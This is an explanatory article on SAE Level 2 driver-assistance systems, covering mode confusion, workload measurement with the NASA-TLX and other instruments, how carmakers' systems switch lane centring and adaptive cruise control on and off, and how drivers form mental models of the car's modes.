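# Mode Confusion, Frustration and Workload in SAE Level 2 Cars

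## Level 2 driving and how a driver's workload is measured

Level 2 driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while a human driver watches the road, corrects the system where necessary and stays responsible for the driving. Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot are examples. The driver has less to do with hands and feet than in an ordinary car, but has to keep track of which functions are on and whether they are working well enough. Mode confusion occurs when the driver loses track and thinks, for instance, that the car is steering when it is not. Workload is roughly how much attention and effort the whole job takes. Researchers studied both subjects in aircraft cockpits long before cars could steer themselves, and much of the vocabulary comes from aviation.

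### The functions and the levels

A Level 2 system combines two functions that can also run separately. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the driver's chosen speed and slows the car to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels, classifies either function alone as Level 1 and both together as Level 2. Ordinary cruise control is Level 0 because it holds a set speed without responding to anything outside the car.

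Lane keeping assistance is easy to mistake for lane centring. Strictly defined, it intervenes only briefly, when the car is about to drift out of its lane, so ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international counterpart of the SAE standard, does not count it as driving automation. The term is also used more loosely. Even *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a critical study of the levels, describes lane keeping assistance as a Level 1 function that keeps the car centred.

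The levels describe the function that is running, and not the car. "Level 2 car" is shorthand for a car that has a Level 2 system on board. Within a few minutes the same car may run at Level 2, at Level 1 and with no automation, and each maker writes its own rules for moving between them. What separates the levels, for the person in the driver's seat, is the division of labour:

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over when the system cannot cope |
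|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 (ACC or lane centring) | Driver and system, one part each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 (both together) | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | The person in the driver's seat, on request |

Going from Level 1 to Level 2 changes only the first column. The duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the car at Level 3, which changes the nature of the driver's job. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor".

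Under the ISO/SAE standard, a driver at Levels 1 and 2 supervises the system, which means monitoring its performance, responding when it does something wrong, and doing the rest of the driving. In SAE International's example, a driver notices in a curve that ACC is not keeping its distance from the car in front, and brakes without first being alerted. Level 3 requires a weaker form of attention, called receptivity. The user may attend to other things as long as a request to take over will get through, just as a person can notice a fire alarm without having been watching it. A Level 2 driver who waits for an alert is doing the Level 3 job in a car that may never issue one. A driver who stops looking at the road with ACC on still has the role of driver under the standard.

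The scheme has many critics. Kim and colleagues point out that SAE wrote it for engineers, while buyers encounter it in news stories and advertising. They cite a European survey in which 92% of consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car had reached that market. They also expect newer, hands-free Level 2 systems to make the levels harder to tell apart, because they look much like Level 3 to the driver. The German highway research institute BASt has proposed three plainer terms for the public: assisted, automated and autonomous driving. "Assisted" covers Levels 1 and 2, so the boundary between assisted and automated driving falls where the driver no longer has to watch the road. The ISO/SAE standard is due for revision.

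### Knowing the mode and knowing the job

A mode is a state of the system that determines what the car does and what the driver must do. A typical Level 2 car has at least four modes: off; standby, in which the system is on but controls neither speed nor steering; ACC alone; and ACC with lane centring. A mode transition is a change from one mode to another, started by either the driver or the system.

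The driver follows these changes using a mental model, an internal picture of what the system does, when it does it and what it is doing now. People's mental models of devices can be wrong. For example, someone who turns a thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster thinks it works like a tap, where more turning gives more flow. Most thermostats leave the heating on until the room reaches the set temperature, so a higher setting does not warm the room faster.

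Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active and what it requires. For example, a phone's owner has mode awareness if they know that the phone is on silent and that they must look at the screen to catch a call. If they believe that the ringer is on, they are experiencing mode confusion. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode they have in mind but is wrong in the actual one, such as leaving the silenced phone in a coat pocket and waiting for it to ring. A driver makes a mode error when they wrongly believe that lane centring is on and relax their grip on the wheel going into a bend.

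Role confusion is another kind of failure, in which the driver identifies the mode correctly but misjudges what it requires of them. The driver knows that the Level 2 system is on, but takes that to mean that the car is handling the traffic and that they don't need to watch it.

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, trace the idea of mode error to the psychologist Donald Norman, who in 1981 described actions that fit a person's analysis of the situation but not the situation itself. Research on text editors in the 1980s dealt with the same problem, because one key could do different things in different modes. Kim and colleagues trace mode awareness to a 1995 paper by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied automation among airline pilots. In that account, mode awareness means knowing which system is active, how well it performs and which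 tasks remain with the human.

Definitions of mode confusion still vary, and Kim and colleagues use the term to include role confusion. Separating the two is useful because a clearer display of the active mode may help a driver who has the wrong mode in mind, but will probably do little for one who reads the display correctly and draws the wrong conclusion from it. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, adopt a further distinction between knowing which modes a car has and how each works, and knowing which one is active now; a driver who knows the modes well can still miss a recent change.

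All of these are states of mind, but a researcher can observe only behaviour. Plum and Shi give the example of a driver who picks up a phone and answers a text message while a Level 2 system is running. The driver may believe that the car is in a mode that permits this, which would be mode confusion. Or the driver may know what the mode requires and have decided that the message matters more, which would be misuse, and better mode awareness would not prevent it. Counting inattentive drivers therefore does not show how many are confused. A driver who misunderstands the system may also behave correctly, either by luck or because the design of the controls encouraged it. Plum and Shi know of no established standard method for measuring mode awareness, and they recommend combining several kinds of evidence.

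### What workload means

Workload has no agreed definition. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 68 definitions. The most useful one for driving is the demands of the task divided by the resources the driver has available to meet them, which Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) adopt in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*. The same stretch of motorway, in the same traffic, can therefore impose a higher workload on a tired driver than on a fresh one. "Cognitive load" is the mental part of workload, as distinct from physical work such as turning the wheel.

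A driver probably has several kinds of mental resources. According to the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same kind. Listening to directions while driving is easier than reading them, because reading and driving both require the eyes. On this view, automating steering and speed frees one set of resources, while supervising the automation uses another. The amounts freed and used are not necessarily equal.

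Overload occurs when demands exceed the driver's capacity, so that performance gets worse despite extra effort. Underload occurs when demands are very low or monotonous and attention drifts. Drivers perform well in the range between the two, where small changes in demand make little difference. Stapel and colleagues describe the relation between demand and workload as U-shaped, meaning that workload can also rise when demand is very low. A driver who notices that they are getting drowsy may work to stay alert, and this effort adds to their workload. Long, uneventful supervision can be tiring for the same reason.

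### The NASA-TLX and its frustration scale

The most common way to measure workload is to ask people to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people fill in during or after a task. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. Five of the scales run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating means the person thinks they did badly. NASA warned in its original manual that this order had confused some people.

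In the full procedure the person also compares the six scales in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times they pick a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the weights and use the raw TLX, which is the plain mean of the six ratings:

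Raw TLX = (mental + physical + temporal + performance + effort + frustration) / 6

Studies disagree on whether dropping the weights makes the score worse. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006), a review by one of the questionnaire's two creators, covers 29 studies that compared the raw and weighted scores. Some found the raw score more sensitive, some less and some equally sensitive, and Hart concluded that "you can take your pick". *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for keeping the weights because the two scores can differ greatly in particular cases.

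Suppose a driver rates a trip at 40 for mental demand, 20 for physical demand, 30 for temporal demand, 30 for performance, 40 for effort and 20 for frustration. The raw TLX is the mean of these six ratings, which is 30. On a second trip the system annoys the driver, and the frustration rating rises to 50 while the other five stay the same. The raw TLX rises by 30/6, or 5 points, to 35. With weights, the total rises by 30 times the driver's frustration weight, divided by 15. That is 0 points for a driver who never picked frustration in the pairs and 10 points for one who picked it every time.

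Frustration is one of the six ratings in the TLX, so a higher frustration rating automatically raises the total. Part of the correlation between frustration and TLX totals therefore comes from the arithmetic, and the correlation alone does not show that frustration causes workload. If the six ratings were uncorrelated and varied equally, frustration would still correlate with the raw total at 1/√6, or about 0.41. To support the causal claim, a study has to show that frustration goes with a rise in something measured separately, such as the mean of the other five ratings or a measure from outside the questionnaire. Adding the ratings together can also hide an effect. If automation lowers physical demand by 30 points and raises frustration by 30, the raw total does not change, and a study that reports only totals will miss both changes.

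The frustration scale also covers more than frustration, since people rate how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed" they felt. A driver frightened by the car may well give a high rating without being frustrated in the ordinary sense, so researchers can't tell from a raised score whether the driver was annoyed or afraid.

The NASA team considered frustration part of workload. Its instructions say that workload may come from the task, from people's feelings about their own performance, from the effort they put in or from the stress and frustration they felt. Hart takes the correlations between the scales as a sign that they all measure some aspect of the same thing. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, doubted that the six items form one good measure. They replaced the frustration item, which asks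 about a feeling, with one on the emotional demand of the task, and the performance item with one on the demand of monitoring one's performance. Their analysis found the new scale an improvement. Driving studies have mostly kept the original, and it is sensible to read their six ratings separately. Hart calls the diagnostic value of the separate scales one of the instrument's continuing strengths.

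Hart saw no useful "redline", or TLX score above which workload is too high, that applies across different tasks. A score of 35 therefore means little except in comparison with another score from the same study.

### Response times, heartbeats and brain signals

The detection-response task (DRT) measures workload without asking drivers for their opinion. While driving, participants respond to a light, a sound or a small vibration on the skin that recurs every 3 to 5 seconds. Slower responses and more misses indicate higher cognitive load, because a mentally busy driver has less capacity to respond to the signal. Stapel and colleagues describe the DRT more precisely as a measure of the ability to shift attention between driving and the signal. They used sounds because a light would compete with the road for visual attention. The DRT follows an international standard, which makes studies easier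 to compare. Its weakness is that responding to the signal is an extra task, which slightly increases the load being measured.

Researchers can measure heart activity continuously without giving the driver an extra task. Mental effort tends to raise the heart rate and make the intervals between beats more regular (lower heart rate variability). But physical demands also affect the heart. Stapel and colleagues note that variability in particular reacts to movement, breathing and speech, which is a problem in a study that asks drivers to think aloud. Fear and excitement can also raise the heart rate.

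Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. One method measures the strength of rhythms in different frequency bands. In their meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) associate stronger alpha and theta rhythms with greater workload but also with fatigue, which is a problem in studies of long supervised drives, where researchers need to distinguish the two. Another method plays a series of identical sounds with an occasional different one, and measures the brain's response to the different sound. A larger response suggests that the driver has more spare mental resources and therefore a lower workload. Vasta and Biondi caution that other mental and physical states, as well as recording faults, also affect many bodily measures.

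### Why the measures disagree

When a task gets harder, these measures often do not all change together, which suggests that workload is not a single quantity. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) reviews cases in which they diverge. In one study, self-rated workload and readings from five different body sensors were largely independent of one another. Across four simulator studies, every increase in task difficulty raised the self-ratings and at least one bodily measure, but which one depended on the task. Some studies found that heart rate variability rose with difficulty, the opposite of the textbook pattern.

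Noise in the instruments explains part of this, but Matthews and colleagues think it doesn't explain all of it. The measures also capture different things. A questionnaire after the drive records how the effort felt or how the driver remembers it, the DRT samples spare attention every few seconds, and a heart monitor picks up arousal from any source. Drivers also get little feedback on how well they are supervising the automation, which makes it hard for them to judge their own effort. Stapel and colleagues found a mismatch between measures when they studied 16 drivers in a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways. Drivers who already owned a Tesla rated their workload lower with the automation on, while the DRT results suggested a higher cognitive load.

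Stapel and colleagues interpret such a result as a sign that drivers underestimate the work of monitoring. This assumes that the questionnaire and the DRT are meant to measure the same quantity and that the questionnaire measured it wrongly. Babaei and colleagues set out the alternative, that "workload" is only a convenient name for whatever a given instrument records. A TLX score and a response time would then be two facts about the driver that don't contradict each other. The frequent divergence between measures favours this second view, or at least a view of workload as several things that sometimes change together. The instruments can still be useful, since Matthews and colleagues point out that a measure can predict something that matters, such as errors, even if nobody can say quite what it measures.

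A slow response to the DRT signal normally indicates a busy mind, but an underloaded driver who has stopped paying attention will also respond slowly. Vasta and Biondi mention a 2018 study in which Biondi and others found poorer detection during Level 2 driving and interpreted it as a sign of lower workload. Stapel and colleagues took slower responses as a sign of higher load. Researchers cannot tell from response times alone which interpretation is right for a given drive, so they also need some record of what the driver was attending to, such as where they were looking.

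## How the car switches its assistance on and off

The driver causes some mode changes by using a button, a pedal or the steering wheel. Others happen without driver input, for example when the system's camera can no longer detect the lane markings.

### The modes

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) is from UNECE, the United Nations commission that writes vehicle rules that many countries apply. It covers the approval of Level 2 systems and formally defines their modes. In off mode, the system cannot assist. In on mode, the driver has asked for assistance, and the system is either active or in standby.

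The regulation divides standby into two forms. In passive standby, the system can become active. In inactive standby, a condition such as an unfastened seat belt prevents it from doing so.

The active condition also covers more than one mode, because ACC can run alone or with lane centring. In a further mode, driver override, the driver's pedal or steering input temporarily takes priority. The regulation lets a system stay formally active during an override, so a display may show no change.

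Ford tells owners of cars with BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, that after they press the brake, ACC and lane keeping "remain on" while BlueCruise goes into standby. But *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that braking fully deactivates the support from BlueCruise and three rival systems until the driver reactivates it. Both statements can be true if Ford means that the functions are still selected but idle. However, an owner could easily take "remain on" to mean that the car is still controlling its speed.

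### What triggers each transition

The table shows the transitions in a typical system. Some cars combine the first three buttons into one or two.

| Trigger | Change of mode | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Main button | Off to standby | Driver |
| Set or resume button | Standby to ACC only, or to ACC with lane centring | Driver |
| Lane-centring button | ACC only to ACC with lane centring, or back | Driver |
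| Brake pedal | Active to standby (in some cars lane centring continues) | Driver |
| Accelerator pedal | Active to driver override of speed | Driver |
| Accelerator released | Driver override to the earlier active mode | System, in response to the driver |
| Steering force | ACC with lane centring to driver override of steering (in some cars lane centring ends) | Driver |
| Lane markings lost | ACC with lane centring to ACC only | System |
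| Lane markings found again | ACC only to ACC with lane centring | System |
| Other system limit exceeded | Active to standby | System |
| Fault in the whole system | Any mode to off | System |

Under the UNECE regulation, the system must be off at the start of every trip, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on. If the driver overrides it with the brake, it must not resume speed control until the driver takes a separate action, such as pressing a button. After an override with the accelerator, it must resume by itself. The force needed to override the steering must not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. If the system detects that it has passed one of its limits, it must go into standby and notify the driver immediately. These rules come from the 2024 text, and the United Nations (2025) has since notified countries of amendments. The rules do not apply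 to every car, because they generally exclude steering functions approved under the older Regulation 79.

Some transitions also depend on time. According to *Deactivating/activating Pilot Assist*, from Volvo Cars' XC40 manual, the car returns to its stored speed when a driver who has accelerated to overtake releases the pedal. But if the driver stays above the stored speed for more than a minute, the system goes into standby, and releasing the pedal no longer brings the assistance back.

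### The same action in different cars

Owner's manuals from three makers show how much the results differ. The Volvo column below combines the XC40 page with *Pilot Assist*, which covers the S60. The Hyundai column comes from two pages of a 2026 manual, *HDA Basic Function Operation* and *LFA Operation*. HDA is Highway Driving Assist, Hyundai's Level 2 system, and LFA is its lane centring. The Tesla column comes from *Autosteer* in the Australian Model Y manual.

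| Event | Volvo | Hyundai | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | Speed control and steering help both stop | Speed control stops, lane centring continues | Autosteer cancels |
| Driver accelerates briefly | Car returns to stored speed afterwards | Temporary override; indicator blinks white | Car returns to set speed afterwards |
| Driver steers | Driver can steer against the assistance | Driver can steer too, but help may stop at larger angles | Autosteer cancels |
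| Driver signals a lane change | Steering help pauses, then returns by itself | Lane centring stops, unless lane-change assistance is on | Car changes lane if conditions allow |
| Lane markings disappear | Steering help stops, speed control continues | Steering help may be limited, depending partly on the vehicle ahead | Car may take its path from the vehicle ahead |

When the driver taps the brake, the Volvo stops helping with the steering, while the Hyundai turns off ACC but keeps centring itself in the lane, a mode the Volvo does not have. Hyundai's *Highway Driving Assist Operation*, from the 2025 Tucson manual, describes the same behaviour. A driver who is used to a Hyundai and rents a Volvo may brake lightly in a bend and wait for steering help that has stopped. The UNECE regulation requires the brake to override speed control but leaves open what happens to the steering, so it does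 not settle which design is right.

Carmakers also disagree about whether lane centring should stay on when the driver steers. Mueller and colleagues compared four systems in cars from model years 2015 to 2023. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise switched lane centring off whenever the driver steered, while Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept it on. Super Cruise could reactivate by itself, but only once the driver had brought the car back to the middle of the lane and the system could detect the lane lines.

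Some researchers argue that the first design protects against mode confusion, because if steering always ends the assistance, a driver who is steering cannot be surprised by a car that steers too. IIHS argues in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* that cancelling lane centring after a small correction discourages people from taking part in the driving. The first design protects against confusion only if drivers know that steering ends the assistance, but most of the 1,260 owners Mueller and colleagues surveyed, including most Tesla and General Motors owners, thought their system stayed on when they steered.

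Even a driver who reads the manual carefully may not be able to work out which mode the car will enter next. Tesla's *Autopilot Features*, a US-English version of the Model Y manual, lists the actions that cancel cruise control separately from those that cancel Autosteer. Taking over the steering appears only on the Autosteer list, which implies that cruise control stays on. But according to the same page, the car slows by regenerative braking when either function cancels, which implies that cruise control goes off too. Tesla also warns that a feature may work differently depending on the software version, so an update could change rules the owner has already learned.

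Hyundai's manual describes another mode that few drivers would expect. If the system cancels because the driver has ignored the warnings to hold the wheel, the car limits its speed to below 40 mph (60 km/h). It still slows for the vehicle ahead, but it does not speed up again until the driver takes the wheel, presses a pedal or uses one of several buttons.

### How lane centring drops out

The transition that is easiest to miss happens when the car loses the lane markings, because the driver does nothing to trigger it and only half of the assistance stops. When a Volvo's camera cannot detect the lane, steering assistance stops, but the car keeps controlling its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Steering assistance resumes when the camera detects the markings again. Volvo Cars says both changes happen "without prior warning".

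When the S60 loses steering assistance, the steering wheel vibrates slightly and a steering-wheel symbol on the display turns from green to grey. In the Hyundai, a white indicator blinks and then turns grey. A Tesla sounds a chime when Autosteer cancels, but there may be no alert if the car has only switched from following the lane markings to following another vehicle. Strictly speaking, the mode has not changed, but the car's path now depends on how well the other driver is driving.

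Volvo Cars' *Tips for using Pilot Assist* tells drivers that they can clearly feel in the wheel whether the system is helping to steer. That is probably true in a bend, where the system has to turn the wheel. On a straight road drivers can feel much less, and one with a loose grip could miss both the vibration and the change of colour.

### Comparing the car with the driver's version of it

The manuals show that even a careful driver can be wrong about the mode. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to check designs, have a way to find where this can happen. They draw one state diagram of the machine's modes and transitions and another of the user's simplified version, then run the same events through both. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed this approach for automated systems in general and later applied it to cars.

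Take a car that behaves like the Volvo, reduced to three modes:

- Button: standby → ACC with lane centring
- Markings lost: ACC with lane centring → ACC only
- Markings found: ACC only → ACC with lane centring
- Brake: either active mode → standby

A driver might carry a simpler version with two modes:

- Button: standby → assisting, meaning that the car steers and controls its speed
- Brake: assisting → standby

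The same trip then looks like this in the two versions:

| Event | Car | Driver's version |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the button | ACC with lane centring | Assisting |
| Markings disappear | **ACC only** | **Assisting** |
| Markings return | ACC with lane centring | Assisting |
| Driver brakes | Standby | Standby |

Between the second and third events, the two versions differ, and the driver believes that the car is steering when it is not. This is mode confusion in the sense that Kim and colleagues take from a 2005 paper by Bredereke and Lankenau. If the road is straight during that time, nothing goes wrong, and the driver has no reason to correct the faulty version.

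A driver's mental model of the system has to be simpler than the system itself, since nobody can drive with the full software specification in mind. The model is adequate if it leaves out only differences that the driver can safely ignore. Eom and Lee (2015), in *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, provide a test for part of this. In their terms, a "state" is an internal configuration of the machine, and a "mode" is a group of states that the driver sees as one. Two states can share a mode only if the driver has the same actions available in both, and if each action leads from both to states that also share a mode. Otherwise, the same action will sometimes have different results in what looks like the same mode.

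A conventional ACC system has six states: off, armed, cancelled, override, speed control and gap control. An armed system has been switched on but not yet started, while a cancelled one was running until the driver interrupted it. Many manufacturers show both states as "standby", even though the driver presses the set button to start an armed system and the resume button to restart a cancelled one. The merged mode therefore fails the test, and Eom and Lee report that drivers often confuse the two states.

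The standby mode in the UNECE regulation has a similar flaw if a display does not show whether the car is in passive standby, where the activation button works, or inactive standby, where it does nothing. Tesla's display distinguishes the two by showing a grey icon when Autosteer is available and no icon when it is not.

A designer who finds such a conflict can split the mode in two, change the machine so that the two states behave alike, or combine the two approaches. Splitting the mode gives the driver more to learn. In Eom and Lee's simulator experiments, changing the machine produced the safer and more acceptable interface.

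Their test is not sufficient for a Level 2 car, because it covers only what follows from the driver's actions. ACC only and ACC with lane centring could pass it as a single "assisting" mode, because the brake sends both to standby and the accelerator overrides both. But with ACC only, the driver has to do all the steering. An adequate test must also separate modes that require different things of the driver. Degani and Heymann's method allows for this, since it compares the machine with the user's tasks as well as with the display. By the same standard, speed control and gap control can share a mode, provided the driver remembers that the car will accelerate to the set speed when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way.

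A computer can do the comparing for larger systems. In *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Shaikh and Krishnan (2013) linked models of an ACC system, a tiring driver and the road. They then used a program called a model checker to search for combinations in which vehicles in a convoy no longer had a safe stopping distance. Finding an unsafe sequence proves that the modelled design is unsafe. Finding none shows only that the design is safe for the number of steps searched, provided that real drivers resemble the modelled one, which Shaikh and Krishnan did not check.

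The main weakness of this approach is that it can prove that a particular simplified version will mislead a driver, but not that any driver holds that version. Eom and Lee add that it cannot detect confusion caused by a vague display, which only experiments with people will reveal.

### How quickly a missed transition matters

The following case is arithmetic, not a finding from any experiment. A car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the middle of its lane. Lane centring drops out silently just as a bend with a radius of 1,000 m begins, and the driver, who believes that the car is steering, does nothing. The car goes straight on while the lane curves away from it. For small distances, the sideways drift after t seconds at speed v in a bend of radius R is:

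Drift = v²t² / 2R = (30² × t²) / (2 × 1,000) = 0.45t² metres

A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a lane 3.5 m wide, has 0.85 m to spare on each side. With a sideways drift of 0.45t² metres after t seconds, it reaches the edge of the lane in about 1.4 seconds, after travelling some 41 m. The drift is easy to overlook at first because it is only 11 cm after half a second, but it reaches 45 cm after one second and 1.8 m after two.

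In a bend of 500 m radius at the same speed, the car would reach the line in about 1 second. At 20 m/s in the original bend, it would take about 2.1 seconds. Real roads usually ease into a bend, so the drift would build up more slowly than in this example. But if the car in the example were already 30 cm towards the outside of the lane, it would cross the line sooner, after 1.1 seconds.

Reminders to hold the wheel come too late to help, because the UNECE regulation allows a system to wait until the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 5 seconds before reminding them, and for up to 5 seconds more if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. The regulation deals with the danger more directly by forbidding a sudden loss of steering support when the system has reached its limits and a front tyre starts to cross the line. The system must then keep assisting "to the extent possible"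 and warn the driver with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. How much it can assist may depend on why it reached its limits. For example, a car that can no longer detect the line has little information to guide its steering.

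## How drivers learn what the car is doing

Drivers learn the complicated rules for switching between modes from advertising, friends, dealers, other cars they have driven and their experience on the road. Psychologists have several accounts of how drivers use these sources to form beliefs about what the car is doing, and surveys give some idea of how often those beliefs are wrong.

### Lasting knowledge and momentary belief

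A driver's mental model includes lasting knowledge about the system, such as "lane centring stops when the camera loses the markings", and a belief about what the system is doing now, such as "lane centring is on". In a 2020 book chapter, Seppelt and Victor called these the general and the applied mental model.

In *From Concept to Action*, Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2024) describe how the general model shapes the applied one by directing the driver's attention. Attention affects what the driver perceives, and perception activates the applied model. For example, a car's steering symbol might turn from green to grey when lane centring drops out. A driver who knows that lane centring can stop while speed control continues has a reason to glance at the symbol where the road paint is worn, but a driver who thinks the assistance is either all on or all off does not.

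A driver's general and applied models may also not match. Mode confusion is an error in the applied model, but most surveys test only the general one. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth propose measuring both in a simulator. They would record what drivers know before the drive, then pause it shortly before each change of automation level and ask them what is going on. Their paper is a research plan and has no results.

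### The perceptual cycle

The psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed in 1976 that thought and action form a loop, now known as the perceptual cycle. Its central idea is the schema, a mental template a person builds from similar past experiences. Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driver error or designer error*, distinguish the lasting template (the genotype schema) from its expression in a particular moment (the phenotype schema). This is close to the distinction between general and applied models.

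For a driver who has just switched on a Level 2 system, the cycle might run as follows:

1. **The world triggers a schema.** The steering symbol turns green, and the driver's template for assisted driving becomes active.
2. **The schema guides action.** The driver loosens their grip, looks further up the road and expects the car to follow the next bend.
3. **Action samples the world.** Where the driver looks and how they hold the wheel determine what they can notice. With a loose grip, they may not feel a slight vibration.
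4. **What the driver notices revises the schema.** If the car runs wide in the bend, the driver may add an exception for sharp bends or switch to a different schema. If it follows the bend, the schema stands.

The cycle can therefore preserve a mistake, because a driver who does not expect the steering to drop out will not look for signs of it and so will probably not find any.

Banks and colleagues used the cycle to analyse the first fatal crash of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, in Florida on 7 May 2016. The car hit the trailer of a lorry crossing the highway. Autopilot had been on for about 37 minutes, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It gave seven visual warnings, six of which escalated to a sound, and each time the driver's hands returned for no more than 3 seconds. The driver had owned the car for about nine months. Banks and colleagues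 think long experience with a mostly reliable system had distorted the driver's idea of what it could do. They argue that a system that works 99.9% of the time makes it harder to form an accurate mental model, because the driver so rarely sees it fail.

On this view, the crash was closer to a designer's error than a driver's. The first official investigation found no defect and blamed human error, though a second agency later criticized Tesla for letting Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for. The analysis is limited because nobody could ask the driver, and the same record would also fit someone who knew Autopilot's limits and took the risk anyway.

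### The counter cycle

In Neisser's loop, information from the world reaches action only by way of a schema. Katherine Plant and Neville Stanton found in 2015 that pilots' accounts of critical incidents often ran the other way round. They called this the counter cycle. Revell, Richardson and colleagues, in *Breaking the cycle of frustration*, report that it made up 42% of the data. The driving examples in this table are only illustrations:

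| Link in the counter cycle | Share of the data | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| World to action | 27% | The wheel vibrates and the driver grips it before thinking about why |
| Action to schema | 8% | The driver touches the brake and this reminds them that braking ends the assistance |
| Schema to world | 7% | The driver expects a drop-out and spots the grey symbol without having done anything |

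Plant attributes the counter cycle to the automatic, skilled behaviour of experts. However, the percentages are based on what pilots said, so they reflect what pilots thought only indirectly. Plant and Stanton noticed that pilots describing the start of a problem concentrated on events and left out their past experience, so they may have used a schema without mentioning it. Revell and colleagues, who applied the cycle to three incidents in a Mercedes, discuss a similar difficulty with drivers who have to think aloud in moving traffic.

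New owners of Level 2 cars are often expert drivers with little experience supervising automation. Their automatic responses come from ordinary cars, where pressing the brake only slows the car. In a Level 2 car, pressing the brake also changes the mode, so a driver can change modes by reflex, without intending to.

### Novakazi's model of understanding

Neisser's cycle does not specify where a driver's schema comes from. Novakazi (2025), in *Perception’s Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, offers an answer based on four studies:

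- a 2018 online survey of about 2,000 drivers in Germany, Spain, the United States and China
- seven months of recordings from 132 cars in Gothenburg in 2018–2019, followed by interviews with 12 drivers
- a 2019 road study near San Francisco with 20 novices, who tried Level 2 and Level 4 modes
- a 2022 road study in Gothenburg with 16 novices, who tried Level 2 and Level 3 modes.

Both road studies used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly does some of the work that participants think the automation is doing.

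Novakazi found that drivers understood the system in three layers rather than in terms of automation levels. The context layer covers when they can use the system, given conditions such as the road, the traffic and their own tiredness. The vehicle layer covers what the car does, and the driver layer covers what they have to do themselves. The layers affect one another. For example, drivers who believe they may give up control also expect the car to do more.

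Six factors influence how drivers perceive the system. Preconceptions, previous experience, perceived safety and trust affect what they expect to see. One participant claimed to have read about the system, although it was a prototype made only for the study. Another thought that anyone who trusted the car could use the system "almost anywhere". While driving, people also draw on the car's behaviour, including how it moves, and on its signals, including displays, sounds and vibrations. A third participant watched the car slow smoothly for merging traffic and concluded that it had detected the vehicles both ahead and behind.

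These factors feed a loop much like Neisser's, in which drivers start with a stored model, compare it with what they perceive during use, and keep or revise it. The stored model stays the same until new information arrives, and every drive that goes as expected confirms it. Novakazi describes a hypothetical system that responds to moving vehicles but not to stationary objects, and a driver who assumes it will stop at red lights. In traffic this belief could appear correct for months, because the car would slow with the vehicle in front. The belief would prove wrong the first time the driver reached a red light with no vehicle ahead.

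The model's main practical implication is that a clearer display alone will not correct a misunderstanding that began before the drive. But Novakazi derived the model by sorting drivers' statements and behaviour into themes, and did not test it on new drivers or estimate how much each of its factors matters.

### Which mode drivers expect after they intervene

In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) tested what people know about transitions. They surveyed 838 licensed drivers online in late 2022 and early 2023, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. About half had used ACC, and a third had used lane keeping assistance. Respondents imagined a driver intervening while a Level 2 system was running, and chose whether the driver or the car would mainly control speed, distance and steering afterwards. The table gives the percentage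 who chose the driver.

| Driver's action | Speed | Distance | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 87.4% | 84.8% | 76.9% |
| Turns the wheel | 46.1% | 47.1% | 93.9% |
| Presses the accelerator | 86.4% | 73.0% | 44.4% |

Kim and colleagues compared these answers with manuals from nine carmakers. All nine systems stop controlling speed when the driver brakes, as most respondents expected. All nine continue to control speed when the driver steers, but about half of the respondents thought the driver would take over speed control. At a motorway exit, a driver who makes this mistake may steer onto the slip road with both feet off the pedals and expect the car to slow down, although the system is still active and set to the motorway speed.

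Almost everyone thought that the driver would be steering after turning the wheel, although only five of the nine systems switch off lane centring at that point. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, most owners thought that their system stayed on when they steered. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the questions were different and a driver can do most of the steering while the system stays on and helps.

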